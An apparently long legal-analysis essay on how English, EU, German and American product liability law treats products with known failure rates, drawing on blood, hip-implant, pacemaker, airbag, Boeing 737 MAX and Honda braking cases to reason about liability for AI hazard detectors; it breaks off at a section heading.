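English law has no comment k. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect", taking all the circumstances into account. The Act implements a 1985 European directive, which a newer one is about to replace in the EU. The wording resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the word "entitled" means that a judge decides what level of safety people have a right to expect, and does not need to know what anyone actually expected.

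The first big test of the Act was *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a High Court case about infected blood. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C through transfusions from March 1988 onward, according to the text of the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. The blood authorities had no screening test for the virus when they supplied the blood, but Mr Justice Burton still held that the infected blood was defective. He refused to consider whether the authorities could have avoided the infection, what precautions would have cost, or how much society benefits from transfusions. The directive had created liability without fault, and he thought that asking what a producer could have done would bring fault back in.

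Burton distinguished standard products, which are made and perform as their producer intends, from non-standard products, which are less safe than intended and cause injury because of that difference. The authorities meant to supply clean blood, so an infected bag was non-standard. The non-standard category is close to the American idea of a manufacturing defect, although Burton said that the American categories had no place in the directive.

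The infection rate therefore mattered little. An infected bag differs from a clean one just as much whether one bag in a hundred carries the virus or one in ten thousand. The rate would have counted only if the public had been fully informed of it and had rightly accepted it. Burton found no such acceptance, because doctors knew about the risk but did not volunteer it, and patients rarely asked. A detector company that widely publicized its miss rate would have a better argument than the blood authorities had that the public had accepted it, but in California the same publicity would do little against a design claim.

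The authorities also raised the development risks defense, which protects a producer if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed it to discover the defect. *The Hepatitis C case*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that the defense failed because the authorities knew blood might carry the infection, even though they could not find it in a particular bag. A company that measured its detector's miss rate before sale would presumably lose the defense for the same reason.

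Burton's reasoning on avoidability is harder to apply to AI. He compared one unit with another, but a detector that misses a hazard is identical to every other copy. That makes it a standard product, and he probably left open whether avoidability could count for those. The analogy with blood is closer if a company sells the outputs one at a time. A model that reads X-rays might produce 10,000 reports, one of which misses a tumor, and the hospital that pays for that report gets something worse than the other 9,999. This assumes that a single report is a product, which is a separate question.

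### A hip that broke in the kitchen

Anthony Wilkes, a builder and plumber, received an artificial left hip in January 2007. Three years later he was walking out of his kitchen when the hip gave way. The steel stem that ran down into his thighbone had snapped at the neck.

The manufacturer, DePuy, had sold nearly 133,000 stems of this generation and had received 26 complaints of fracture, six of them at the neck. That is about one fracture in 5,100 stems, and one neck fracture in 22,000. (The judgment gives the overall rate as 0.195 percent, which is ten times too high.) These figures may somewhat understate the risk, since they include only reported fractures, and recently sold stems had had little time to break. DePuy had sold 10,275 stems in Wilkes's size and knew of two neck fractures among them. That is a higher rate, about one in 5,100, but two cases are too few to show that the size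 was weaker.

In *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016), Mr Justice Hickinbottom of the High Court ruled for DePuy and rejected much of Burton's method. He thought sorting products into standard and non-standard was unnecessary and potentially dangerous. For example, DePuy's specification allowed the grooves around the neck to have a radius of between 0.05 and 0.1 millimeters at the bottom. Wilkes's lawyer argued that Wilkes's stem might have been at the tight end of that range and others at the loose end, which would make his stem non-standard and DePuy's evidence about the design's benefits irrelevant. Hickinbottom considered this a distraction from the real issue of whether the stem was safe enough.

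He also held that how easily a maker could have removed a risk may, in an appropriate case, affect the safety that people are entitled to expect, but that a judge should rarely consider this in isolation. He cited an earlier case in which customers had scalded themselves on hot drinks from McDonald's. The restaurants could have removed the danger by serving the drinks cold, but customers wanted them hot.

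The expert for Wilkes, an engineer with a background in aerospace, blamed the grooves, which concentrate stress. The grooves were meant to help the stem hold a ceramic head, but Wilkes had a metal one. The expert proposed a thicker neck, gentler grooves, or forming the grooves by rolling instead of cutting. DePuy's expert replied that a thicker neck might mean removing more bone and might knock against the bone that remained. Grooves also allowed hospitals to stock one stem for both kinds of head, so nobody could mistakenly fit a ceramic head to a smooth neck and risk shattering it. The judge found that Wilkes's expert had not considered the drawbacks of his changes. DePuy's argument was much the same as the one Ford had made about its car seat in Illinois, and it succeeded even though English law does not formally require a claimant to prove a safer alternative design.

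Hickinbottom gave weight to several other facts. DePuy had tested the stem for ten million cycles, twice as many as the standard required, and at a heavier load. Regulators had approved it, and the instructions to surgeons warned of fracture. A patient whose stem breaks needs another operation, which is unpleasant but less serious than many things that can go wrong with a medical product. No one had shown that another model carried less risk or none. Wilkes's surgeons replaced the broken stem with a different model, and in 2015 that one broke too.

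Hickinbottom did accept in the judgment that a court might find a hypothetical drug defective if it helped most patients but killed or seriously injured a minority for reasons nobody could discover. The example could apply to a trained model that performs well on average but fails badly, and inexplicably, with one group of people.

### What the public was entitled to expect of metal hips

In 2018 Mrs Justice Andrews decided a much larger case against DePuy. The company's Pinnacle system gave surgeons a choice of materials for the ball and the socket, and the 312 claimants had received versions in which both were metal. Such joints shed tiny metal particles. The claimants said that their bodies had reacted to the debris and that the damage forced them to have the joints replaced, an operation surgeons call a revision.

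The claimants mainly argued that the shedding was itself a defect. Andrews disagreed in her own summary, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018), noting that all metal-on-metal hips shed debris in normal use. She added that neither the recorded number of bad reactions nor the calculated chance of a revision was enough by itself to make the shedding a defect.

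The claimants argued in the alternative that these hips failed more often than they should have. The British Orthopaedic Association (2018) reports that Andrews compared them with hips that had a metal ball in a plastic socket, the older type that the metal ones were supposed to improve on. The public was entitled to expect that the new hip would be no more likely than the older type to fail in its first ten years. After a four-month trial, she could not conclude that the risk was materially greater, and DePuy won.

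Crown Office Chambers' *Pinnacle Metal on Metal Hip Group Litigation* (2018), a note by barristers on DePuy's side, explains that Andrews sided with Hickinbottom over Burton. In suitable cases, a product's benefits, its cost and the avoidability of the risk could all count in deciding whether it was defective. A detector's misses would then be roughly comparable to the metal debris from a metal hip, and the injured person would have to show that the detector missed materially more than whatever people would otherwise have used.

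### A pacemaker 17 times as likely to fail

Claimants have sometimes won on failure rates alone. In 2005 the company that imported Boston Scientific's pacemakers into Germany told doctors that a seal inside some of them might degrade and drain the battery early, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). The company recommended that they consider replacing the devices. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) recount that surgeons did so, but nobody examined the old pacemakers before discarding them. Health insurers that sued to recover the cost of the operations could not show that any particular pacemaker had a bad seal, only that the risk of failure was 17 to 20 times the usual level.

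The EU Court of Justice held in March 2015 that this kind of evidence could suffice. In the central passage, which Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Don't skip a beat*, the court reasoned that people who depend on a pacemaker are especially vulnerable and entitled to expect an especially high level of safety. If devices in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat all of them as defective without proof of a fault in the one at issue. A companion case applied the same reasoning to implantable defibrillators, which shock a heart back into rhythm.

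The court did not say how far above normal a failure rate must be for a device to count as defective. The rate in this case was very high, and a patient who waited for proof that their own device was faulty might die. Melnitchouk and colleagues describe the decision as limited to life-sustaining devices but note that national courts might apply it more widely.

A ratio as large as 17 also helps with causation. Suppose a defect multiplies the risk of failure by R. Among products in the group that fail, the share that would not have failed at the normal rate is

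(R − 1) / R

For R = 17 the share is 94 percent, so a court can be fairly confident that the defect caused any particular failure. For R = 2 the share is half, and below that the failure would more likely than not have happened anyway. For this reason, DePuy's lawyer argued in the High Court that Wilkes had to prove that the defect had more than doubled the risk. Hickinbottom did not need to decide the point and declined to.

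The same calculation can help someone injured because a detector missed a hazard. If a software update raises the miss rate from one hazard in 10,000 to one in 2,000, four in five misses are due to the update. Replaying the recording of the accident through the earlier version would show whether the update caused this miss.

### Why the statistics failed in Hastings

John Hastings received a metal-on-metal hip, the MITCH–Accolade, in 2009 and needed a revision in 2012. British guidance set a benchmark of no more than 10 percent of hips needing revision within ten years. The national registry of joint operations put the figure for his model at 23.2 percent. Yet he lost his case in two Scottish courts and again in the UK Supreme Court, in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd* (2022).

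The two sides agreed on the legal test, which resembled the one in *Gee*. Hastings's hip was defective if it was less safe, by more than a trivial amount, than the existing non-metal-on-metal hips that surgeons would otherwise have used. They also agreed that there was no reliable statistical evidence of this. Hastings's lawyers called no statistician and did not challenge the other side's, Robert Platt of McGill University, who gave several reasons to distrust the registry figure.

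Leaving out two surgeons' patients lowered the ten-year revision rate from 23.2 to 14.3 percent. One surgeon had implanted 18 of these hips and revised ten, and the other had implanted 77 and revised 25. Both sides accepted that the benchmark figures also left out such surgeons, so excluding these two made the comparison more consistent.

The patients were also unusual, because surgeons tended to choose this hip for younger and more active people, mostly men, who wear out hips of any kind faster. Publicity about metal-on-metal hips may also have raised the revision rate. Surgeons who feared tissue damage became quicker to operate, so some patients had revisions that they would not have had with another hip in the same condition.

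Even the adjusted rate of 14.3 percent was above the 10 percent benchmark, but the hip passed because the sample was small. The orthopaedic panel that rates hips counts a model as meeting the benchmark if 10 percent lies within its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. For Hastings's hip, the interval ran from 9.8 to 20.7 percent. With four times as many patients and the same results, it would have narrowed to roughly 12 to 17 percent, and the hip would have failed. This test favours makers that have sold few units. The burden of proof has a similar effect in court, because any doubt left by limited data counts against the claimant.

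Hastings argued that he could win without statistics, by relying on surgeons' worries, the withdrawal of the product and the official safety alerts. Lord Lloyd-Jones, writing for a unanimous court, rejected this argument. The surgeons had been worried about metal-on-metal hips in general, whose revision rates varied enormously between models. The makers had stopped selling this model for commercial reasons, as annual sales fell from 973 in 2008 to 29 in 2011. The alerts were the most promising evidence, since the regulator and the makers had both warned about this combination of parts in 2012. But both warnings rested on a revision rate of 10.7 percent after four years among 271 patients, and Platt's criticisms also applied to that figure.

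The court accepted that the alerts had been necessary when the regulator and the makers issued them, but still allowed the later analysis to undermine them. Under the Act, a judge decides what safety people were entitled to expect at the time of supply, but may use everything learned since then to decide how safe the product actually was. Later evidence can help either side. For example, it may show that a detector that seemed acceptable at launch was much worse than its maker's tests suggested.

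Field data about detectors would have the same weaknesses as the hip registry's data. A detector used mostly on foggy coastal roads will miss more objects than a rival used in the desert, even if it is the better detector. But an expert can run both detectors on the same recordings, while nobody can test two hip implants in the same joint. Using the same recordings removes the differences between users that badly weakened Hastings's case.

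Small samples are still a problem. If a detector misses one of 10,000 hazards in a test, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,800 to one in 395,000. If 100,000 detectors then encounter a million hazards in a year of use and miss 100, the range narrows to between about one in 8,200 and one in 12,300. The company can collect such figures only if it finds out about the misses, and it has some reason not to search for them thoroughly.

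### The German case of the broken ceramic insert

In August 2007 a German patient received an artificial hip whose socket had a ceramic lining 36 millimeters in diameter. The lining broke, and surgeons replaced the hip in July 2011. She lost her lawsuit, even though an expert reported that 0.82 percent of the manufacturer's linings of this size and material broke, about four times the 0.2 percent rate for linings in the same material across all sizes.

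*Produkthaftung* (2023), a decision of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, sets out a two-step test for a design defect. First, the maker must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology allow and that it can reasonably bear. A safer design normally counts as available only when it is ready for mass production. Second, if the danger is unavoidable, the court must weigh the extent and probability of the harm against the product's benefits and decide whether the maker should have sold it at all. Section 2(b) of the American Restatement has no general second step. A German court could in principle find a detector defective because its misses were intolerable, even if nobody could have reduced them.

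At the first step, the patient proposed a newer ceramic that was already on the market. In hindsight it did not break less often, so the court did not regard it as a safer alternative. At the second step, the court considered why the breakage rate was higher. A larger ball moves more freely and is less likely to slip out of its socket, but it leaves room only for a thinner lining, and thin ceramic breaks more easily. Surgeons chose the size according to how much protection against dislocation the patient needed. The manufacturer had accepted more breakages in return for fewer dislocations, just as a designer who moves a detector's threshold accepts more errors of one kind in return for fewer of another.

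The German judges thought it would be more informative to compare the lining with others of the same size and material from other manufacturers. There wasn't enough data to do so, because makers had received few reports of fractures and those were inconsistent. This weakened the patient's case, since she had to prove the defect. The appeal court's appointed expert, who had reported the fracture rates, suspected poorly controlled manufacturing but could only name it as a possible cause.

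She also argued that the maker should have warned of the higher risk. Under German law, a maker that sells a product with unavoidable dangers must generally warn about those that users do not already know. The court rejected her argument because the first fractures of these linings came to light in 2009, two years after her operation, and the linings had passed their bursting tests. A company that had measured its product's failure rate before sale could hardly argue that it did not know the risk.

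The patient also tried to rely on the *Boston Scientific* ruling. The Bundesgerichtshof left open whether that ruling extends to hip implants, on which German courts and scholars disagree. The pacemaker patients had surgery because of a suspected defect, before anything failed, whereas her surgeons operated because the lining had broken. Suspicion about the product group had therefore not caused her injury.

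### Zero failures, the usual rate or the best available

A claimant hardly needs statistics if the product is held to a standard of zero failures. Cunningham's allegations were enough under that standard, and so was the English blood patients' evidence, because the judges in both cases regarded the infection as foreign to the product. Judges have refused to apply the standard to hip implants. The Bundesgerichtshof reasoned that in 2007 nobody could rule out fractures of ceramic linings, so patients were not entitled to expect that none would ever break. Machine-learning components are probably in the same position, since everyone who builds them knows they make some mistakes.

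When a product is judged against the usual failure rate, the result depends heavily on which products count as similar. Most manufacturers of artificial hips sold metal-on-metal versions in the 2000s. If Andrews had compared DePuy's hip only with those, an industry-wide mistake would have become the standard. She and the Scottish courts avoided this by comparing the new hips with the older types that patients would otherwise have received. The German comparison was narrower, and it would have shown no defect if every maker's 36-millimeter linings had broken equally often. The maker of a camera-only detector will likewise prefer a comparison with other camera-only detectors, while a claimant will want one that includes detectors with radar.

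Requiring a product to be as safe as the best one available is a harder standard, and no court in these cases adopted it outright. The British Act does not require a judge to infer a defect merely because a safer product came out later, and Hickinbottom added that a design is not defective just because someone can imagine a safer one. But some courts used standards that come close. The 10 percent benchmark in *Hastings* was the revision rate that official guidance associated with the best hips, and the German test compares a design with the latest technology ready for production. Suppose most detectors miss one hazard in 8,000 and the best misses one in 50,000 at a similar price. A detector that misses one in 10,000 is better than most, but in a German court its maker would have to explain why it had not used the better design.

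Some AI products have no close predecessor. A court following Andrews's approach would then ask what people would have used instead, which may be a human lookout or nothing at all. Few employers keep a registry of what their lookouts miss, so a claimant who has to prove that an AI detector is worse than a person may find even less data than Hastings did.

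## BMW's airbags and Boeing's 737 MAX

The German court that decided the hip-lining case had set out its test for design defects in a 2009 case about a BMW whose side airbags went off without a collision. The airbags fired because the car was vibrating much as it would in a crash, and no second kind of sensor checked whether anything had hit it. Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar weakness. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, even though the aircraft had two such sensors. Two crashes killed 346 people. In both cases it was possible to identify a cross-check that the maker had left out, but nobody could identify one for hepatitis in donated blood.

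### Side airbags set off by a rough road

On April 24, 2003, both side airbags on the driver's side of a BMW 330d fired while the car was moving. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved edge of the road. He also said the airbags had injured his carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and that he then had a stroke. He sued BMW for pain and suffering and asked the courts to declare it liable for his future losses.

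He lost in two courts. The second, the Higher Regional Court in Jena, relied on an expert and attributed the misfire to hard blows to the car's underbody, which had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. The court found no manufacturing defect because the system had behaved as designed, and no design defect because, in its view, the state of the art offered no way to prevent such misfires.

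The expert had described a possible improvement: carmakers could mount ultrasonic sensors around the vehicle to detect contact with an object, and the system could check them, along with the existing sensors, before firing the airbags. The Jena court dismissed such improvements as elaborate, expensive and not state of the art.

The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) overturned that decision in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009; roughly, "On a carmaker's liability for airbags that misfire"). BMW had sold the car before a 2002 reform, so the driver could claim for pain and suffering only under ordinary tort law. This made little difference to the question of defect, because the court applies the same safety standard under tort law as under Germany's Product Liability Act.

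### The BGH's questions in order

The BGH first asks what the latest science and technology allowed when the maker put the product on the market. Industry custom does not settle this, because an industry's precautions may lag behind what is technically possible. The Jena court had contradicted itself by accepting that further precautions were possible and then placing them beyond the state of the art. The BGH suspected that the Jena court had looked only at what carmakers usually did.

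That rule helps the injured person, but a safer design counts only if it was ready for series production, so the maker does not have to use one that engineers have only sketched or are still testing. The BGH did not say whether ultrasonic sensors had reached that stage by March 2000, when the car was first registered. For a trained model, a research paper that reports half as many misses would presumably not be enough. A competitor's detector already sold with a cross-check would be much better evidence.

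If a safer design was available, the court asks whether it was reasonable to expect the maker to use it. The greater the danger, the more the maker must do, and a threat to life or health justifies more expense than a threat to property. The court also considers production costs, consumer habits, how well the changed product would sell, and the ratio of costs to benefits. It compares this weighing to the American risk-utility test. Because a misfiring airbag can kill, carmakers must eliminate the risk as far as is technically possible and economically reasonable. The Jena judges had called the extra sensors costly but had made no findings to show whether the cost was too high.

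If the Jena judges meant that no better design was feasible, the BGH said, they should have weighed the danger against the benefits, as the court later did for the hip lining, and decided whether BMW could sell the car with side airbags at all. BMW could presumably have shown that side airbags protect many more people than they injure, but the judgment gives no figures for either.

Even if the maker may sell the product, it must still warn users. According to the BGH, a warning lets users decide for themselves whether the benefits are worth the danger and gives them a chance to protect themselves. If health is at stake, a serious suspicion of harm is enough to require a warning. Because the warning comes last in the sequence, a maker can't substitute it for a design change that is feasible and reasonable. *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung* (Spitzer 2010)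 comments on an Austrian case about a car heater in which the design test appears in almost the same words.

### What BMW knew before the sale

BMW also relied on the development risks defense, which had failed for the English blood authorities. The Jena court had accepted that BMW learned of the problem in this model no earlier than August 3, 2000, though the car had been on the road since March. On that August date, BMW gained access to a report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had analyzed 692 accidents with suspected airbag malfunctions.

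The BGH found two mistakes in this. First, the defense depends on what knowledge was objectively available, so it does not matter when a company read a report. Second, BMW already knew about the danger. In 1999 it had recalled the previous model in Mexico and the United States and changed the airbag controller's software because side airbags were misfiring. The car in this case had a newer airbag system with software revised again, and BMW believed the problem was gone.

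The court held that a maker cannot use the defense just because it wrongly believed it had fixed a known danger. The defense applies only if the general risk of error in the chosen design was undiscoverable, and BMW knew of that risk even if it did not know that this car still had it.

This part of the judgment applies directly to trained models, because companies usually respond to known errors by retraining. Suppose the detector company finds that its product misses pedestrians at dusk, retrains the model and ships the new version, honestly believing the problem is solved. If someone is then hurt at dusk, a German court would probably not accept that the risk had been undiscoverable. The company would do better to show that it had tested the new version thoroughly and that no better design was ready for production.

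The BGH sent the case back to Jena to establish the missing facts, including whether the extra sensors were feasible and affordable. The Jena judges had doubted that a warning would have prevented the accident, but the BGH said a court may presume that people heed a clear warning unless the circumstances suggest otherwise. It added that BMW might still have had a duty to respond to dangers that became apparent after the sale, whatever it could have known when it sold the car.

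### One sensor on an aircraft that had two

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and farther forward. They made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow at a high angle of attack, meaning that the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle, as it does shortly before a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically tilts the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

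The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), false data from a single sensor activated MCAS in both crashes. The software also kept repeating its command. If a pilot used the trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again five seconds after the pilot released them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes both flights in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. Indonesian investigators later found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few pushes, and the crash killed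 all 189 people on board.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on March 10, 2019, its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right one. The recorded data suggest that the pilots switched off the stabilizer's motor, which also stopped MCAS. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The motor appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS again commanded the nose down. All 157 people on board died.

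### Pilots as the cross-check

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS acting when it should not as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It chose this rating because it assumed that pilots would notice the resulting movement and correct it at once.

Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would and observing how pilots responded, but it did not simulate a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Those pilots had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one tested in the simulator. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how all these alerts would affect pilots' reactions.

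Another crew had coped with the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The captain switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. The aircraft landed safely, which the FAA took as evidence that an average crew could handle the failure. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software, but a second aircraft crashed four months later.

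Companies that sell AI products also often rely on a person to catch the errors. The Boeing investigation suggests how to test whether that person can. The maker has to reproduce the conditions in which the system fails, including any other problems the same fault causes. Showing that people respond correctly to a single wrong output in a quiet room isn't enough.

### What the redesign changed

The new MCAS software compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees on the two fatal flights, so this check would very probably have stopped MCAS from acting on either flight.

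Boeing had to choose the 5.5-degree limit much as a detector's designer chooses a threshold. The two sensors never agree perfectly, because manufacturing tolerances vary their readings and air flows differently along each side of the fuselage. A lower limit would switch MCAS off needlessly, and a higher one would let more false readings through.

With only two readings, the software can detect that one is probably wrong but not which one, so it abstains. This is acceptable because MCAS matters only in conditions that an airliner rarely enters. Abstention is riskier for an airbag, because if the ultrasonic sensors suggested for the BMW missed a real collision, the system might not deploy an airbag that the driver needed. On remand, BMW could have argued that the extra sensors would replace one danger with another.

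The FAA also describes changes that limit the damage if MCAS still acts wrongly. MCAS can now make only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises too high, and that command can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees. If commands still add up, the software stops them while the pilots have enough control through the column alone. These limits don't change the rate of false sensor readings. Similarly, a company that has reduced its model's errors as far as it can may still be able to offer a safer design by limiting what a single error can do, and a claimant in a lawsuit could propose such a limit as the alternative design.

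An American claimant would have had little trouble finding an alternative design for MCAS. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and its display software already compared the two so that it could show pilots a message when the readings differed. Boeing had intended the message to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS. The later redesign would have been of limited use as evidence, because American federal courts generally do not admit a later repair to prove a defect, although they may admit it to show that the change was feasible if the maker disputes that.

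### Failure rates tied to severity

Aviation regulators do what product liability courts have mostly avoided, and state in advance how often a system may fail. The tolerated probability depends on how bad the result would be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that explains the rule, gives these approximate limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour |
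|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The regulation uses words such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA treats the numbers as helpful but not always sufficient evidence that a design complies. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer therefore cannot justify relying on one critical sensor by proving that it almost never fails.

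FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when Boeing designed the 737 MAX, already stated that single failures "should not prevent continued safe flight and landing". MCAS probably passed because of its severity rating, which depended on the assumption that pilots would correct an unwanted command. Under that assumption, a false reading from one sensor did not count as a threat to safe flight. On the 2024 figures, moving the hazard from "major" to "catastrophic" would make the tolerated probability 10,000 times lower, and the rule against single failures would prohibit the one-sensor design.

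A second sensor is of little use if it has stopped working and nobody has noticed. The FAA calls this a latent failure. Before 2024, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause an accident. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, requires manufacturers to limit the chance of a catastrophe from two failures if either could go undetected for more than one flight. A company that adds a cross-check to a trained model likewise has to detect when the cross-check stops working.

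The hazard detector shows how much the severity rating matters. Suppose each use lasts an hour. With 100 million uses and 20 injuries a year, the detector's misses injure someone once every five million hours. If the injuries are serious but affect one person at a time, they would count as hazardous, and the limit would be one in 10 million hours. The detector's rate is twice that, but the FAA may accept up to three times the limit. If each accident could kill several people, the limit would be one in a billion hours, and the detector's rate would be 200 times that.

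Severity matters under the Hand formula and the BGH's test too, but so does the cost of precautions. The aviation limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures do not depend on cost, so a manufacturer cannot certify an aircraft if no affordable design meets them. This keeps a product with too dangerous a residual error off the market, which is what Parish wanted for backyard trampolines but could not get from a court. A regulator can impose that result more easily, partly because it sets the limit before anyone builds the product and applies the same limit to every manufacturer.

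### How the Boeing lawsuits ended

Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that MCAS had contributed to the crashes. It settled nearly all the civil suits on confidential terms, so only a few reached a jury. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports that the first trial, in November 2025, ended with an award of $28.45 million to a victim's widower. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. In August another awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). All three victims died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

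Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had refused to settle because she wanted a jury to hold Boeing accountable. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that at the trial she heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash. The jury therefore had to decide only how much the family should receive, not whether MCAS was defective.

Because Boeing accepted liability, no court ruled on the design. Lawyers cannot cite these verdicts as precedent that a safety system must compare its sensors, and the size of the awards does not measure how bad the design was. This is a loss for the law on error rates, since few cases show so clearly that a maker left out a cheap cross-check. The best account of what was wrong with MCAS comes from investigators and regulators, who were not applying product liability law.

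### Where trained models differ

Neither the airbag system nor MCAS used machine learning. MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its designers intended, whereas a trained model often fails by misinterpreting a good image. Comparing two cameras would detect a broken one, but if both feed the same model, the model may well miss the same pedestrian in both images.

The BMW is the closer comparison because its sensors registered real vibrations, which the system misclassified as a crash. A second vibration sensor would probably have registered the same jolt. The expert's proposal was better because it added a different kind of information, namely whether anything had touched the car. A detector company that wants to catch its camera model's mistakes has a similar reason to consider radar.

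Aviation's numerical limits are harder to transfer. Nobody can establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours by running the finished product alone. To be 95 percent confident of that rate, the detector company would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take its 100,000 detectors 30 years. Aircraft manufacturers calculate such rates for systems that combine several components, which rarely fail and do not fail for the same reason. Two models trained on similar data may well fail for the same reason, so a company that multiplied their error rates could badly underestimate the risk.

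The FAA recognizes that such calculations are not enough for complex software. According to its guidance, an advisory group doubted in 1998 whether methods designed for simpler systems would cover highly integrated electronics. Manufacturers therefore also use what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined process of writing down what the software must do and verifying that it does it. This is difficult for a vision model because nobody can write down in advance what every pedestrian looks like. The company can specify how often the model may miss a pedestrian, but someone still has to decide whether that error rate is low enough.

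## Emergency braking that misfires and gun detection that misses

In March 2026, Honda defended its braking system before a California jury against complaints of false positives, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software looks for guns in security camera footage, faces a lawsuit in Tennessee over a false negative, a gun that the software missed. Both companies have admitted that their products are imperfect, so the dispute is about how much imperfection the law allows.

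### How the car decides to brake

Honda Sensing, the company's package of driver aids, uses a radar at the front of the car and a camera near the rearview mirror. Its braking component is the Collision Mitigation Braking System. In systems of this kind, the radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, and software uses the camera image to identify the object. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to collision. A car traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) will hit a stationary object 45 meters ahead in 1.5 seconds. If the software classifies the object as being in the car's path and the time to collision is short enough, it warns the driver and then brakes.

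An emergency braking system has to decide before a collision is certain, because braking at the last moment does little good. A steel plate in the road, or a car parked on the outside of a bend, can briefly look like an obstacle straight ahead. Waiting another half second to be sure would use up 15 of the 45 meters. The designer can reduce false stops by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, but the car will then brake later for real obstacles or miss them altogether, as in a lawsuit against Tesla.

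### A standard of no false stops

Three California owners of Honda CR-Vs sued American Honda in 2018. In *Kathleen A. Cadena, et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2024), Judge Michael Fitzgerald of the US District Court for the Central District of California let buyers in nine states sue as classes over CR-Vs from the 2017 to 2019 model years and Accords from 2018 to 2020.

The plaintiffs' technical expert, Roland Hoover, had worked as a chassis engineer for Hyundai and Kia. He thought the system "should never activate hard braking in the absence of an imminent collision". He relied partly on Honda's specification, under which "any false positives are considered unacceptable". Honda objected that Hoover had not inspected the cars or examined the software, and that he could not describe the defect, its cause or its remedy. Fitzgerald replied that an expert may rely on the manufacturer's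 documents, and he found the description of the defect good enough for this stage of the case.

The public version of the order is redacted in places and names no fix. Some drivers who complained to Honda were told that none was available, according to Gibbs Mura's *Honda Accord and CR-V Automatic Braking Lawsuit*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2020, Honda asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not explained how it should have resolved the defects, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*. In an injury case in a state that follows section 2(b), a claimant who could not propose a fix would probably lose.

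Hoover's standard amounts to zero failures, which judges refused to apply to hip implants. Fitzgerald did not have to decide whether it was right for braking software, but Honda's specification makes it harder for the company to call the standard absurd. The specification probably would not make each false stop a manufacturing defect, since every car ran the software Honda intended, but jurors in a design case may still hold a company to its own goal. A company that instead specifies a tolerable rate of false stops avoids this problem but creates another by recording that it expected some.

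Honda also pointed to its owner's manual, which warned that the system may "misrecognize objects and apply brakes unexpectedly". Fitzgerald was not persuaded, because disclosing a product's limitations is not the same as disclosing a defect. When the product has a known error rate, it is hard to tell which of the two a company has disclosed. The quoted warning gives no frequency, so a buyer could not tell whether to expect one false stop in the life of the car or one a month. In November 2025, Fitzgerald let some claims continue in a second braking case against Honda because drivers who leased their cars did not have full access to the manual, according to Law360's *Andrea Sivakova v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc*.

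### Overpaying for the car

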